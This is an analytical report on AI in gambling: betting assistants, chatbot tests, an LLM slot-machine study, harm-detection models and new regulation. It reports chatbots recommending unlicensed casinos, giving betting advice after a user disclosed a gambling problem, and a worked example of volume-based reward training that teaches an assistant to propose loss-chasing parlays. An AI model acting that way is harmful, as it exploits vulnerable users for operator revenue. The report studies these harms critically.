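However, people go to forums to talk about gambling, while a bookmaker's customer may type only "four legs for tonight". People with a gambling disorder also often hide it. And account records are already informative. *Use of artificial intelligence within the gambling field*, the plan for a research review, describes two algorithms that Auer and Griffiths trained on casino records to predict which players would report a gambling problem. The better one had an AUC of 0.73, meaning that, given one player with a problem and one without, it would score the first higher 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

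Gambling operators can already learn a good deal about customers from their betting records, and nobody appears to have measured how much conversation would add. It probably adds most when there are few records, as with new customers. A general chatbot has no betting records, but it may have months of conversation about a person's job, debts and loneliness.

### Trust in a friendly adviser

There is good evidence that AI can persuade people in conversation, but it comes from politics and charity. There is less evidence about trust. In *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, the journalist Landymore (2026) writes that people tend to trust chatbots uncritically because the answers sound definitive and the reasoning is opaque, but did not measure this.

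A bookmaker's own assistant may earn less trust, because customers know who owns it and can watch its picks lose. Customers learn slowly from results, though. If an assistant picked even-chance bets at random at odds of −110, about 31% of its users would still be ahead after 100 bets, and many of them would conclude that it was good at this. Knowing who owns the assistant protects customers better, but users of a general chatbot don't have that protection. Testing directly whether people trust a bet more when an assistant suggests it would require proposing the same bet to similar people through an assistant and through an advertisement.

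### Rewarding betting volume

Suppose a customer tells an assistant that they're down $100 and annoyed. The assistant can suggest a break or propose an $8 parlay that would win the money back if it hit. The company trains the assistant with a reward equal to the amount the customer stakes in the next hour, which averages $2 after the assistant suggests a break and $9 after it proposes the parlay.

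If the assistant starts out choosing each reply half the time, the average reward is $5.50. A common training method raises a reply's score when it earns more than the average. With a learning rate of 0.1, one try of the parlay raises its score from 0 to 0.1 × (9 − 5.50) × 0.5 = 0.175, and the score for suggesting a break falls by the same amount. The chance of proposing the parlay next time is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.35)) ≈ 59%

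Over thousands of conversations, the assistant would come to propose a parlay nearly every time someone complained of a loss, without anyone having told it about loss-chasing.

This is how the method works in general, and DraftKings' casino model suggests that companies are willing to use money as the training signal. There is no public sign that a bookmaker has trained a conversational assistant this way, and many assistants probably run on a general model with written instructions. But a company that tests ten sets of instructions on live customers and keeps the one that leads them to bet the most gets a weaker version of the same effect.

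An operator might also reward the assistant for long-term revenue instead of betting volume, since customers who lose too fast tend to leave. That would restrain the assistant with casual customers, but least with people who keep coming back however much they lose.

### How general chatbots answer gambling questions

General chatbots show how an assistant behaves when no bookmaker has shaped it. *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* (Peigné and Portocarrero, 2026) reports a two-week test by the journalism organization Investigate Europe, which published the results with the Guardian and other media. Reporters questioned seven chatbots in ten European countries, using the national languages. For example, they asked for the casinos with the biggest bonuses or for sites that don't check a user's age. Three quarters of the replies recommended unlicensed sites.

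| Chatbot | What the reporters saw | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Most likely to avoid naming unlicensed operators | None from Anthropic |
| ChatGPT | Listed ten casinos in Greece, all on the regulator's blacklist; sometimes added warnings | OpenAI said ChatGPT refuses requests that facilitate illicit behavior, and had done so here |
| Copilot | Recommended unlicensed casinos in Austria; in France, listed risky sites but warned of fraud and did not encourage their use | Microsoft cited several layers of protection and said it encourages users to check sources |
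| Gemini, Grok and Meta AI | Named unlicensed operators in all ten countries when reporters asked for sites without the usual protections | None from Google, X or Meta |
| Le Chat | Routinely promoted unlicensed sites, including in France, its home country | None from Mistral |

The three-quarters figure partly reflects questions that asked for a site that breaks the rules. But the blacklisted Greek casinos also came up in answers to ordinary questions about good bonuses and fast payouts, which makes OpenAI's reply hard to accept. When reporters asked about casinos outside Britain's self-exclusion scheme, all seven chatbots, including Claude, named some. Peigné and Portocarrero give no counts for each product, so the size of Claude's lead is unknown.

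Paulo Dimas of the Center for Responsible AI, a Portuguese research organization, told the reporters that illegal operators flood the web with promotional pages and that models learn from them. If so, the problem extends beyond gambling. Landymore describes a test in which the company Podqi asked chatbots where to buy 151 brands. Risky shops, such as sites impersonating real retailers, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Those rates are far below three quarters, but Podqi's questions asked for real shops, while some of the reporters asked for lax casinos.

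A Dutch test from August and September 2026 had a similar result. *New study finds AI assistants wrongly label unlicensed casinos as KSA-approved* (Evans, 2026) reports that all ten assistants named at least one casino without a Dutch license. *Dutch Study Finds All 10 AI Assistants Named Unlicensed Casinos* (Tupikova, 2026) adds that there were nine questions and that three assistants listed such casinos as legal. The test's publisher was a quality mark for affiliates, the websites that earn money by referring customers to casinos. Chatbots compete with affiliates for those referrals, so the publisher has an interest in the result. The test was also easy to fail, since an assistant that named an unlicensed casino in only a quarter of its answers would have a 92% chance of doing so at least once in nine questions.

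The most careful of the newer tests concerns betting on elections, which Texas law forbids. In *Do chatbots help Texans bet on elections?*, Prem and Kshirsagar (2026) asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok, ten times each, about the Texas Senate race in October 2026. The user in the question lived in Austin, wanted to stake $100, and asked for the odds and a place to bet. In 48 of 50 runs the chatbot pointed to a prediction market, a site where people trade contracts on future events, and in 37 it presented this as a lawful way to bet. Every chatbot pointed to a prediction market in at least eight of its ten runs, so the caution that set Claude apart in March didn't carry over to this question.

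When asked in a separate conversation whether election betting is legal in Texas, the chatbots mentioned the state ban every time, but fewer than half of their answers to the person who wanted to bet mentioned it. Whether the ban covers federally regulated markets is in dispute, so a chatbot can't settle the question, but it could raise it before sending someone to bet $100. Prem and Kshirsagar also note that Kalshi and Polymarket, the two markets that kept coming up, have announced partnerships to put their data into results from Google, Perplexity and Grok. A user who takes a chatbot for a neutral adviser may not know about these partnerships.

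These tests show that chatbots do little to steer people toward legal or safer options. Because the user in every test had already decided to gamble, the tests do not show whether a chatbot makes anyone want to bet.

### When the user mentions a gambling problem

Tulane University's *I Asked AI Chatbots About Problem Gambling* (2025) summarizes a test by a reporter at CNET, a technology news site. The reporter asked for sports betting advice, mentioned a gambling problem in a second question, then asked for betting advice again. ChatGPT and Gemini both gave recommendations without acknowledging the problem. Yumei He, who teaches management science at Tulane, thought the models had probably given more weight to the first betting request than to the mention of a gambling problem.

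The CNET test was one reporter's conversation with models from September 2025, which companies have since replaced. The Texas test can't show whether newer models do better, because Prem and Kshirsagar used accounts with no history. The CNET test would be easy to repeat by running the same conversation fifty times with and without the disclosure and counting how often the betting advice changes.

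Ordinary safety testing would probably miss harmful personalized wagers. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) argues that most evaluations cover risks that apply to all users, such as help with cyberattacks, but the same advice can be harmless to one person and harmful to another. For example, a grader who reads a suggested $50 parlay without the user's earlier messages has no reason to mark it as unsafe.

Direct questions about gambling problems get better answers, though still flawed ones. In *Can Large Language Models address problem gambling?*, researchers turned the nine questions of the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI) into prompts for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and 23 treatment professionals judged the replies without knowing which model had written them. They saw strengths in both models, but also found that some replies encouraged continued gambling, were too wordy, or used phrases that a client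 could easily misread.

### Language models at a simulated slot machine

An assistant that suggests stakes may itself be prone to bad bets, even before anyone rewards it for volume. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six models play a simulated slot machine: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemma-2-9B, Anthropic's Claude-3.5-Haiku and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B. Each game started with a pretend $100. A spin won 30% of the time and paid three times the stake, so it lost 10% of the stake on average, and the best decision was to stop at once. Every bet was $10 in half of the games, and the model chose a stake from $5 to $100 each round in the other half. Each model played 1,600 games of each kind.

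With fixed bets, the models went bankrupt in 0% to 3.1% of games. When they could choose their own bets, every model went bankrupt more often, in 5% to 72% of games. LLaMA's rate rose the most, from 0.4% to 72.3%. After a loss, models that could choose raised the share of their balance at risk by 58% on average, counting any reductions as zero. At that rate, a model that bet $10 of its $100 and lost would next bet about $14 of the remaining $90.

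Some of the gap comes from bet size, since $100 can disappear in one spin at the highest stake but lasts at least ten spins at $10. Lee and colleagues therefore tested three of the models with the same maximum bet in both groups and required the fixed group to stake the maximum every time. The models that could choose bet less per spin but kept playing, and they still went bankrupt more often, by 7 to 45 percentage points depending on the maximum.

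A further experiment with LLaMA gave it one more freedom at a time:

| What LLaMA could decide | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| Only whether to play, at $70 a round | 2% |
| Its stake, once, up to $70 | 5% |
| Its stake every round, up to $70 | 85% |
| Its stake every round, up to the whole balance | 80% |

Bankruptcies jumped when the model could pick a new stake after a loss. With a fixed stake, it usually stopped at its first loss, and in comparable runs it often never bet, so part of the gap reflects whether the model started playing. Separately, in an investment game where every gamble lost money on average, asking models to set their own profit target increased the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. The models also often raised the target as they went.

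An assistant that proposes a new stake after each result would be making the decision these models handled worst. A customer who says "help me get to $200 tonight" also sets the kind of target that led the models to take more risk. A designer could fix the stake before the session, outside the model's control. Lee and colleagues found that instructing the models to maximize expected value also narrowed the gap between fixed and chosen bets.

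But the models were gambling with their own pretend balance, and might be more careful when advising a person. All six are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and Lee and colleagues leave larger models to future work. The study is a good reason to test stake suggestions before release, but it doesn't show what a current assistant would suggest.

Lee and colleagues' study also doesn't show that models have an addiction, despite its title. They use "addiction-like" for a pattern of choices and make no claim about craving or withdrawal. Gambling disorder also involves distress or impairment in a person's life, whereas a model starts each game with a new $100 and has no living expenses. In the two models whose internals they could access, Lee and colleagues found that adding to the model's internal state a pattern computed from its own bold bets made it bet more, and removing the pattern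 made it bet less. This is evidence that the pattern affects bet size, but not that the model gambles compulsively.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have measured harm to bettors from AI-generated wagers, although there is considerable research on AI and gambling. *A Reproducible LLM-Assisted Framework for Mapping AI Research in Gambling Studies* counts 899 publications from 2010 to 2025 and traces a shift from poker-playing programs toward sports betting and consumer protection. The evidence for the amplification argument comes from separate studies of its parts, and most of those studies don't involve generative AI.

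A useful experiment would randomly assign bettors to one of four versions of the same app, with identical prices:

| Group | What the app offers |
|---|---|
| A | A standard menu of bets |
| B | The same menu, ranked for each person by a simple model |
| C | An assistant that composes bets on request, without personal data |
| D | The same assistant, with the person's betting record and past conversations |

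Comparing B with A would measure the effect of simple personalization, and comparing D with B would measure what generative AI adds. If B and D had similar results, the objection about simple models would be right. Comparing D with C would show how much the personal data matters.

Researchers could start by adapting the experiment in *Effects of inducements on sports gambling and decision-errors*, which gave money to 622 men under 40 who were interested in the Euro 2024 football championship and let them place up to six realistic bets. Replacing the special offers it tested with the four apps would show whether an assistant changes how much people stake and which bets they choose. This version couldn't show harm, because participants wouldn't be risking their own money.

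Measuring harm would take a trial with real accounts, lasting perhaps a year. The main outcomes would be PGSI scores before and after, and bank records of gambling with every operator, along with missed payments. Researchers would have to register the analysis in advance and compare everyone as assigned, which the Australian opt-out trial didn't do. Suppose 4% of bettors would score 8 or more without the assistant and 5% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, each group needs about

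7.84 × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 6,700 people

or roughly 27,000 in all. Differences in stakes would show up with far fewer.

It would be wrong to give an assistant built to raise betting to people who already have gambling problems. Researchers could instead remove the assistant at random from customers who have it, cap deposits in every group, and stop early if one group's finances got worse. An operator could do much of this alone. If FanDuel chose AceAI's first users at random, it could use its existing records to check whether they staked more than other customers, and would only have to add a survey to learn whether gambling had harmed any of them.

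## Using the same data to protect bettors

An operator that surveys some of its customers about harm can identify patterns in their account records that are associated with reported harm, then look for those patterns in other customers' records. Harm-detection systems work roughly this way, and they could reach people who would never call a helpline. *Multimodal Generative AI and Foundation Models for Behavioural Health in Online Gambling* (Samsel, Noaeen and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about 71% of people with problematic gambling have never sought treatment.

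### From account records to a risk score

Detection starts with features, which are numbers computed from an account's history. Typical ones are the number of deposits per session, withdrawals the customer cancelled, failed payments, and how today's stakes compare with the customer's usual ones.

The simplest systems add up points. *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) describes one that five large operators developed through the Senet Group, a British industry organization. It scores nine markers of harm from 0 to 3 each. Warning signs include a deposit 2.5 times the customer's six-month average and 20 or more deposits in 28 days. A total of 8 or more leads to an intervention. When researchers applied the markers to bwin's sports betting records, fewer than 1% of players scored that high on an average day.

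A machine-learning model estimates how much weight to give each feature using past customers labeled as having a gambling problem or not. Self-exclusion is a convenient label because every operator has a list of customers who asked to be barred. One Canadian study compared 2,157 online gamblers who had excluded themselves with 17,526 who hadn't, and the best predictor of self-exclusion was how much the amount bet varied from session to session.

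Auer and Griffiths argue that self-exclusion is a poor proxy for problem gambling. Many people with gambling problems never exclude themselves, and many people exclude themselves for other reasons. Among players who chose to close their accounts for six months, just over half did so within a week of opening them, which left little time to develop a problem there. Answers to the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI) are a better label, but an operator has them only for customers who agree to answer.

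The score then has to lead to some action. Fanatics, an American sportsbook, uses a system called Neccton that rates each player on dozens of indicators. Anthony D'Angelo, its head of responsible gaming, told the Washington Examiner that frequent cancelled withdrawals or failed payments raise the score, and that staff then review the account. They may message the player or suspend them temporarily or permanently. Fanatics also uses language models to look for signs of distress in customers' messages to the company.

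### How well the models predict

Auer and Griffiths obtained records from a European online casino that offered the PGSI as a voluntary test on its website. Between September 2021 and February 2022, 1,287 players took it. A suspicious number, 60, answered "almost always" to every question, so Auer and Griffiths removed players who had rushed through the form. Of the remaining 945, 248 (26%) scored 8 or more.

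The researchers summarized each player's previous 30 days and trained two kinds of model on 80% of the players. Both combine many small decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions about the data. When tested on the other 20%, a random forest reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.73 and gradient boosting reached 0.67.

The AUC is the share of pairs, each with one problem gambler and one other player, in which the problem gambler gets the higher risk score. Suppose two problem gamblers get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three other players get 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The problem gambler has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. A perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

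The test group had about 189 players, of whom about 49 would have been problem gamblers. With so few, the random forest's true AUC could be anywhere from about 0.64 to 0.82, and its lead over the other model may be due to chance. Still, its measured AUC of 0.73 matches the result of an earlier study of online poker players. Models trained on older records from a different site did worse, with AUCs of 0.58 to 0.66.

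The players' average records were not what one might expect:

| Average over the previous 30 days | PGSI score of 8 or more | Lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Amount deposited | €432 | €631 |
| Days gambled | 5.8 | 8.3 |
| Result per day of gambling | €68 lost | €4 won |
| Deposits per session | 1.41 | 1.04 |
| Sessions that ended with less than €5 in the account | 78% | 65% |
| Took a break from play | 46% | 12% |

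People with gambling problems deposited less in total and played on fewer days, so a system that looked only for big spenders would have missed many of them. Auer and Griffiths think that breaks from play explain the lower totals, and the number of breaks was one of the random forest's most important inputs. The model may therefore be identifying, to some extent, people who have already noticed that something is wrong. The losses per day are also partly luck, because the other players won money on average even though the casino has an edge over everyone.

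The sample was also unusual because the players had gone to the casino's responsible gambling page and chosen to take a test. A model trained on them may do worse on customers who have never wondered about their gambling. Auer works for the company behind Neccton, so he has a commercial interest in showing that prediction works.

Newer studies report more impressive numbers, mostly because they use different measures. In *Integration of artificial intelligence-based solutions into electronic gaming machines for responsible gambling*, Makhubela, Daniyan and colleagues (2026) sorted gambling records into responsible, intermediate and irresponsible with 99.2% accuracy, while precision and recall were both 85.7%. Accuracy is the easiest of these figures to inflate, because if 5% of players have a problem, a model that classifies every player as having no problem is 95% accurate. *Money and mental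 health*, a review of research on financial data, also mentions random forests that predicted problem gambling with more than 80% accuracy. In Auer and Griffiths's sample, classifying every player as having no problem would have been 74% accurate.

*Gambling and problem gambling among male junior elite footballers in Sweden* reports an AUC of 0.721 without any account data, using a survey that asked about depression and about which games the players gambled on. It describes this as moderate discrimination, which also fairly describes 0.73.

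Earlier warning may be possible. *Use of artificial intelligence within the gambling field* cites research in which behavior in the first seven days of an account predicted high-risk gambling later. That research used only account data, so it shows only that early behavior predicts later behavior, which is easier to predict than whether someone comes to harm.

### Most flags are wrong

Sensitivity is the share of people with a problem whom a system flags, and specificity is the share of people without one whom it correctly leaves alone. Take a site with 1,000 players, 5% of whom have a gambling problem, and a system with 70% sensitivity and 70% specificity:

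| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling problem | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| No gambling problem | 285 | 665 | 950 |
| Total | 320 | 680 | 1,000 |

Of the 320 people the system flags, 35 (11%) have a gambling problem. This share, called the positive predictive value, is low because people without a problem outnumber those with one 19 to 1, so even a modest error rate among them produces many false alarms. The example slightly overstates the system's accuracy. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a model with an AUC of 0.73 can reach only about 67% on both measures at once.

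The same system looks much better or worse depending on who is in the pool:

| Share of players with a problem | Correct flags per 1,000 players | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 297 | 2% |
| 5% | 35 | 285 | 11% |
| 26%, as in the casino sample | 182 | 222 | 45% |

An operator can raise the cut-off to get fewer false alarms. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a cut-off that catches 15 of the 50 people with a problem would miss the other 35. It would also flag 55 people without one, so 21% of the flags would be right.

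When only 11% of flagged customers have a gambling problem, a company can't reasonably tell a customer that they have one, demand bank statements or close the account based on the score alone. Withholding a bonus is easier to justify because a mistake costs the customer little. A $10 bonus bet at even chances and odds of −110 is worth about $4.55, so wrongly withholding it from 285 people costs them about $1,300 in all, or $37 for each of the 35 people correctly flagged. If the bonus would have led each of those 35 to lose more than $37 extra, withholding it saves customers more than it costs them. In the invented casino above, a bonus led players with gambling problems to lose an extra $80.

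Withholding a bonus doesn't require accusing anyone, since customers usually don't know about a bonus they weren't sent. The main cost falls on the operator, which gives up whatever the 320 people would have lost. So the flags may be too inaccurate to justify suspending accounts, but that is a weak argument for continuing to send those customers bonuses.

### Limits, feedback, pop-ups and self-exclusion

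Most tools that operators offer depend on the bettor to act. The most direct test of these tools is the experiment behind Stanford IFDM's *Sports Betting's Rise and the Line Between Entertainment and Problem Gambling* (2026). Brown, Grasley and Guido used online ads to recruit 444 people who had bet at least $100 in the previous month, and got permission to collect the betting histories from their accounts.

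They first looked at whether bettors would set limits below their usual weekly stakes. Participants mostly didn't want limits, mainly because they were unsure how much they would want to bet in the future. For example, someone who doesn't yet know whether their team will make the playoffs may not want to decide in August how much they can bet in January.

Brown, Grasley and Guido also showed people their past results to see whether this would correct their belief that they would break even. It didn't, because participants already remembered their losses and thought the future would be different.

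To measure self-control, the researchers paid bettors for each dollar they cut from their betting, and worked out from the response how much people wanted to cut down. The average bettor would have given up 0.7 cents to bet a dollar less. The researchers put the effect of overoptimism at about 7 cents per dollar, so they concluded that it was the larger problem.

Self-control may matter a good deal for some bettors, which an average would not show. One in five participants said they bet too much. If they accounted for all of the desire to cut down, each would pay 3.5 cents per dollar, half the overoptimism effect. People willing to share their betting records may also have less serious gambling problems than those who hide them.

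Brown, Grasley and Guido conclude that voluntary limits and loss reports are largely ineffective, though they think protective tools of some kind have a place. They found that few bettors choose a tight limit, which leaves open whether such limits help those who choose them or would help as a default.

Records from Massachusetts are consistent with this. In a quarterly report to the state's regulator, DraftKings (2025) wrote that 5.56% of its active players there had any limit in place in the third quarter of 2025. While 4.22% had a deposit limit, only 0.15% had a limit on losses, which cause the harm.

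Feedback is far more popular. DraftKings says nearly half of its players used My Stat Sheet, which shows their deposits, wagers and net results, within a year of its launch. In the first quarter of 2025, 70,664 Massachusetts customers opened it an average of almost five times each. DraftKings presents this as support for responsible play, but visit counts don't show whether anyone then bet less. Seeing a running total could even lead someone who is chasing losses to bet more. *Unmasking Risky Habits*, a machine-learning study of problem gamblers, presents nudges such as loss limits and personalized feedback more favorably, citing promising results in physical casinos.

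ProPublica's reporter and Joe Early both kept betting through such messages, which gives little reason to trust pop-ups that a customer can dismiss with one tap. But these are only two anecdotes, and messages might work better on gamblers in less trouble. Interrupting play without giving a reason may be worse than not interrupting it, since one experiment described earlier found that an enforced break with no message made gamblers more eager to continue.

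Self-exclusion at least stops customers from betting on that site. Massachusetts customers used the DraftKings app to exclude themselves 720 times in the third quarter of 2025, and took 1,446 shorter "cool-off" breaks. At the European casino, nearly half of the players with gambling problems had taken such a break in the previous month. They played on fewer days than other customers, but lost an average of €68 on the days they did play. The breaks may well have kept their total losses down, but didn't make the next session any safer.

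Measures that don't depend on a decision in the moment have better support. People bet less on a slower roulette game, and Australian bettors who stopped receiving direct marketing reported betting less, though the true effect was probably smaller than that trial found. Samsel and colleagues cite an Australian natural experiment in which restrictions on access to gambling machines were associated with less harm. An operator could likewise slow down flagged customers' bets and stop sending them offers, without waiting for them to ask.

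### The model that DraftKings shelved

In 2024, Jason Robins, the chief executive of DraftKings, said "the job is to help identify" people with gambling issues, according to Legal Sports Report's *DraftKings CEO*. The New York Times reported that a DraftKings team had used customer data to predict who might become a problem gambler. One member, Jake Shannin, said that "even with simple rules" the team could do better than guessing which customers would eventually need help, according to the Times article as quoted by Defector.

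In early 2025 the team was due to present the model to DraftKings officials, including Lori Kalani, the chief responsible gambling officer. The company canceled the meeting on the day it was scheduled. Two former employees said that DraftKings had also shelved two other attempts to build similar algorithms. Kalani told the Times that company leaders had made a "collective decision" not to use predictive technology for problem gambling because "it wasn't evidence-based". She called the existing system a "better methodology".

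If she meant that nobody can predict gambling problems from account data, published research contradicts her. Auer and Griffiths's paper had been out for more than two years, and the result for poker players was even older. Shannin's claim was modest, and an AUC of 0.73 is clearly better than guessing.

Kalani may have meant that there is little evidence that acting on a prediction helps the customer, which is a much better argument. The studies above measure how well a model sorts people, and the trial by Brown, Grasley and Guido gives no reason to think that a flagged customer would benefit from a suggestion to set a limit. This particular model may also have been flawed. Its accuracy isn't public, and if the team used DraftKings' past interventions as the training label, the model would have learned to copy the existing system, including whatever that system missed.

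But the same standard should apply to the system DraftKings kept, which did little to slow the reporter down in Pearson and Alcantara's test. DraftKings may have internal evidence that its method works better, but it hasn't published a comparison.

DraftKings could also have easily gathered the evidence it lacked. To find out whether its casino bonus model worked, the company had an analyst test it on real customers. It could have tested the harm model too, by stopping promotions for a random half of the customers the model flagged and comparing the two halves' deposits and failed payments a few months later. This test would have cost little and been less risky for customers than the bonus test. DraftKings tested the bonus model but dropped the harm model, which suggests that evidence wasn't its only consideration, though former employees' accounts can't establish what the others were.

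### The same signals, used to sell

Zahra Shakeri of the University of Toronto, who has worked on AI systems that detect risky gambling, told the Washington Examiner that companies could repurpose such models to find the customers most responsive to promotions. They would hardly need to change the inputs. In the Canadian study of self-exclusion, the amount people bet from promotional offers helped predict who would later ask to be barred, and a model for targeting bonuses would be designed to detect that same responsiveness.

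Here is how a company could use four common signals in either direction. The entries are illustrations and don't describe any particular operator:

| Signal | Response that protects | Response that sells |
|---|---|---|
| The customer cancels a withdrawal | Pay out anyway, or make withdrawals impossible to cancel | Offer a bonus for leaving the money in the account |
| Three deposits in one evening | Send nothing more that night | Suggest a fourth while the person is still playing |
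| The balance drops below $5 | Let the session end | Send a bonus bet |
| A distressed message to customer support | Pass it to a trained specialist | Apologize with free credit |

The city of Baltimore sued DraftKings and FanDuel in 2025, accusing them of using the signals to sell bets. The allegations are unproven. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, lists the lawsuit under alleged harm to people with gambling disorders by a "machine-learning predictive targeting system."

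In Shakeri's view, the question is "what objective we allow it to optimize". Much depends on how the risk score connects to the system that sends offers. If a high score blocks promotions automatically, the marketing team can't use it for anything else. If marketing staff can see the score or feed it to the bonus model, a model trained on revenue will use it in whatever way raises revenue. That would often mean sending more offers to people at high risk, even if nobody planned it. It is safer to give the promotions system only a list of people it may not contact, with no scores or reasons.

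An outside inspector can check who receives a casino's offers more easily than what the casino intends. In the example site with 1,000 players, the detection system flags 320, so if the casino sent 100 bonuses at random, about 32 would go to flagged customers. If it blocked offers to flagged customers, none would. The bonus model from the earlier example picked 30 people with gambling problems and 70 without. The detection system would flag 21 from each group, so 42 of the 100 bonuses would go to flagged customers. A gap of 10 in a single week could be chance, but the same gap every week could not. An inspector could run this check without knowing whether any individual has a gambling problem, even though most of the flags are wrong.

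An operator could pass such a check by flagging almost no one. The Senet Group's markers, which picked out fewer than 1% of bwin's players on an average day, would leave nearly all of the casino's bonuses unchanged. An inspector would also have to compare the share of customers flagged with the share who report problems in an anonymous survey.

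## Where laws and regulators draw the line

Whether a casino may legally steer bonuses toward customers it has flagged as at risk depends on where it operates. *Maine Has No Rule on AI in Gambling* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that Maine's draft code for online casinos doesn't add a rule on AI, but New York's gambling regulator wants to bar companies from using AI to tailor offers at all.

Laws and proposals differ in what they forbid:

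| What the rule restricts | Example | What an operator may not do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| An input | Illinois HB 1565 | Collect data in order to predict how a person will gamble | Stalled in 2025 |
| A purpose | New York State Gaming Commission proposal | Use AI to tailor offers or suggest wagers | Proposed in October 2026 |
| A target | British license conditions | Market to customers who show strong signs of harm | In force |
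| A product | Federal SAFE Bet Act | Use AI to create betting products | Pending |

The SAFE Bet Act, which Representative Paul Tonko and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2024, would stop sportsbooks from using AI to track individual bettors, generate personalized promotions or create betting products. It would also require deposit limits and checks on whether customers can afford their bets. This summary comes from *Sports Betting And Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a bill tracker on a site that campaigns against the industry. The bill was still pending in late 2025 and will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

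### Betting history

Illinois SB 2398 would impose the same three bans as the federal bill, and Oklahoma's HB 1537 is similar. Both bills stalled in 2025. In New York, Assembly Bill A8916 would prohibit online sportsbooks from using AI to track bettors and personalize advertisements. It has been in committee since January 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08916* (2025).

A ban on tracking bettors would stop harm detection as well as personalized bonuses unless it made an exception for safety, because both use the same records. To avoid this, Illinois HB 1565 would base its ban on intent, forbidding data collection with "the intent to predict how the participant will gamble". But that wording could still cover harm models, which also predict how someone will gamble, and an operator could collect the data to detect fraud and find another use for it later.

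Europe and Britain rely on data protection law, which lets people object to the use of their data for direct marketing. Since May 2025, the Gambling Commission has also required online operators in Britain to let customers choose which products they want marketing about and through which channels, so a customer can accept emails about sports betting and refuse texts about casino games.

A consent requirement does little to protect people with gambling problems if they will agree anyway. In *RTM v Bonne Terre* (2025), a recovering gambling addict sued companies in the Sky Betting and Gaming group, which Flutter owns, in the High Court in London. The companies said he had agreed to their cookies and marketing. The judge found that his gambling had so impaired his ability to choose that his consent wasn't valid, which made the profiling and marketing that relied on it unlawful.

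On that reasoning, an operator can break the law by sending a text to someone who asked for it. But the operator can't see a customer's state of mind, and the risk scores described above are wrong about most of the people they flag. It could still treat a high score as a reason to doubt the person's consent, which would cost it little beyond the lost bets. However, this was a trial judge's ruling on one man's circumstances, and a higher court could reject it. It doesn't establish that problem gamblers in general can't consent.

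### Tailored offers and suggested wagers

The New York State Gaming Commission published a draft of its AI rule in March 2026 and took comments until May 15. Gaming Intelligence reported that the draft would restrict the use of AI to offer customers "personalized promotions or suggested wagers or wager amounts". The restriction on wager amounts would cover a stake already filled in on the bet slip. Operators could still use AI to monitor customers for signs of problem gambling, according to Legal Sports Report's *New York Sports Betting Regulator Proposes Using Biometrics For All Bets*. The draft would therefore let operators keep the data and the model but restrict how they use them.

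On October 9 the commission formally proposed the rule, along with another on at-risk bettors. The first rule covers every gambling licensee in the state, not only sportsbooks (Tupikova, 2026, *New York Proposes Banning AI-Tailored Gambling Offers*). It is not binding until the commission adopts it. The commission's chair, Brian O'Dwyer, told the industry to solve the problem itself or face a solution "they may not like" (Pearson, 2026, *New York Plans Stronger Sports Betting Regulation to Curb Gambling Addiction*). Pearson also quotes a leading advocate who dismissed the rules as "the appearance of reform".

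The proposal's main strength is that a regulator wouldn't have to prove harm. An AI-chosen bonus would break the rule whether it went to a problem gambler or to someone who bets $5 a month. This would make the rule easy to enforce against something like Tabcorp's daily in-app offers, but it would also ban some offers that hurt nobody.

The distinction between a bet the customer chooses and one the software suggests is harder to apply to an assistant such as AceAI. A customer who names four legs for the software to assemble has chosen the bet, but one who types "give me something good for tonight" and gets four legs back has received a suggestion. Many requests will fall in between, such as when a customer names two legs and asks for two more. A home page that shows one person a parlay at the top and another a single bet is also making a suggestion, though an operator would probably call it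 sorting.

New York also has a financial interest in the result, because the state takes 51% of sportsbooks' revenue from mobile betting. If a bonus leads someone to lose an extra $35, about $18 goes to the state. *New York Wants Sportsbooks To Pursue You More Sustainably* (2026), from the same campaigning site, objects to this conflict of interest. The conflict doesn't show that the commission will be lenient, and the commission proposed the rule despite it.

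Other New York bills would restrict the messages themselves. Senate Bill S5537 would ban push notifications and texts from sportsbook apps. Newsday describes a proposal against AI-tailored notifications, which reach gamblers' phones even when the app is closed, and reports that some of the largest betting sites oppose it. A third bill, according to the text published by the New York State Senate, would prohibit advertising odds boosts and similar offers and set a limit of $5,000 in 24 hours. A flat ban on notifications is cruder than the commission's rule, but an inspector could check compliance with a phone.

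Britain limits the terms of bonus offers. Since January 2026, operators there may not make customers stake a bonus more than ten times before withdrawing winnings, or require them to use more than one type of gambling product to qualify. If a £10 bonus had to be staked 35 times, a customer would have to place £350 of bets and, at a 5% edge, would lose £17.50 on average, more than the bonus was worth. At ten times, the customer would place £100 of bets and lose £5 on average, ending up slightly ahead. The rule applies whether the bonus recipient was chosen by an AI, by an employee or at random.

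### Customers at risk

New York's other proposed rule would make sportsbooks check on customers whose activity crosses set thresholds, effectively adopting guidelines already used in New Jersey. New Jersey then went further in October by writing ten automated triggers, three phases of intervention and account closures into regulation, though it softened its earlier draft, according to Tupikova (2026), in *New Jersey Makes Online Problem Gambling Triggers Mandatory*.

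New York's March draft had eleven triggers, including:

- depositing more than $10,000 in 24 hours, or more than $100,000 in three months;
- betting more than $1 million in three months;
- cancelling a withdrawal three times in ten days;
- ending two sessions in a week with less than $1 in the account;
- visiting the self-exclusion page three times in 30 days without finishing the process.

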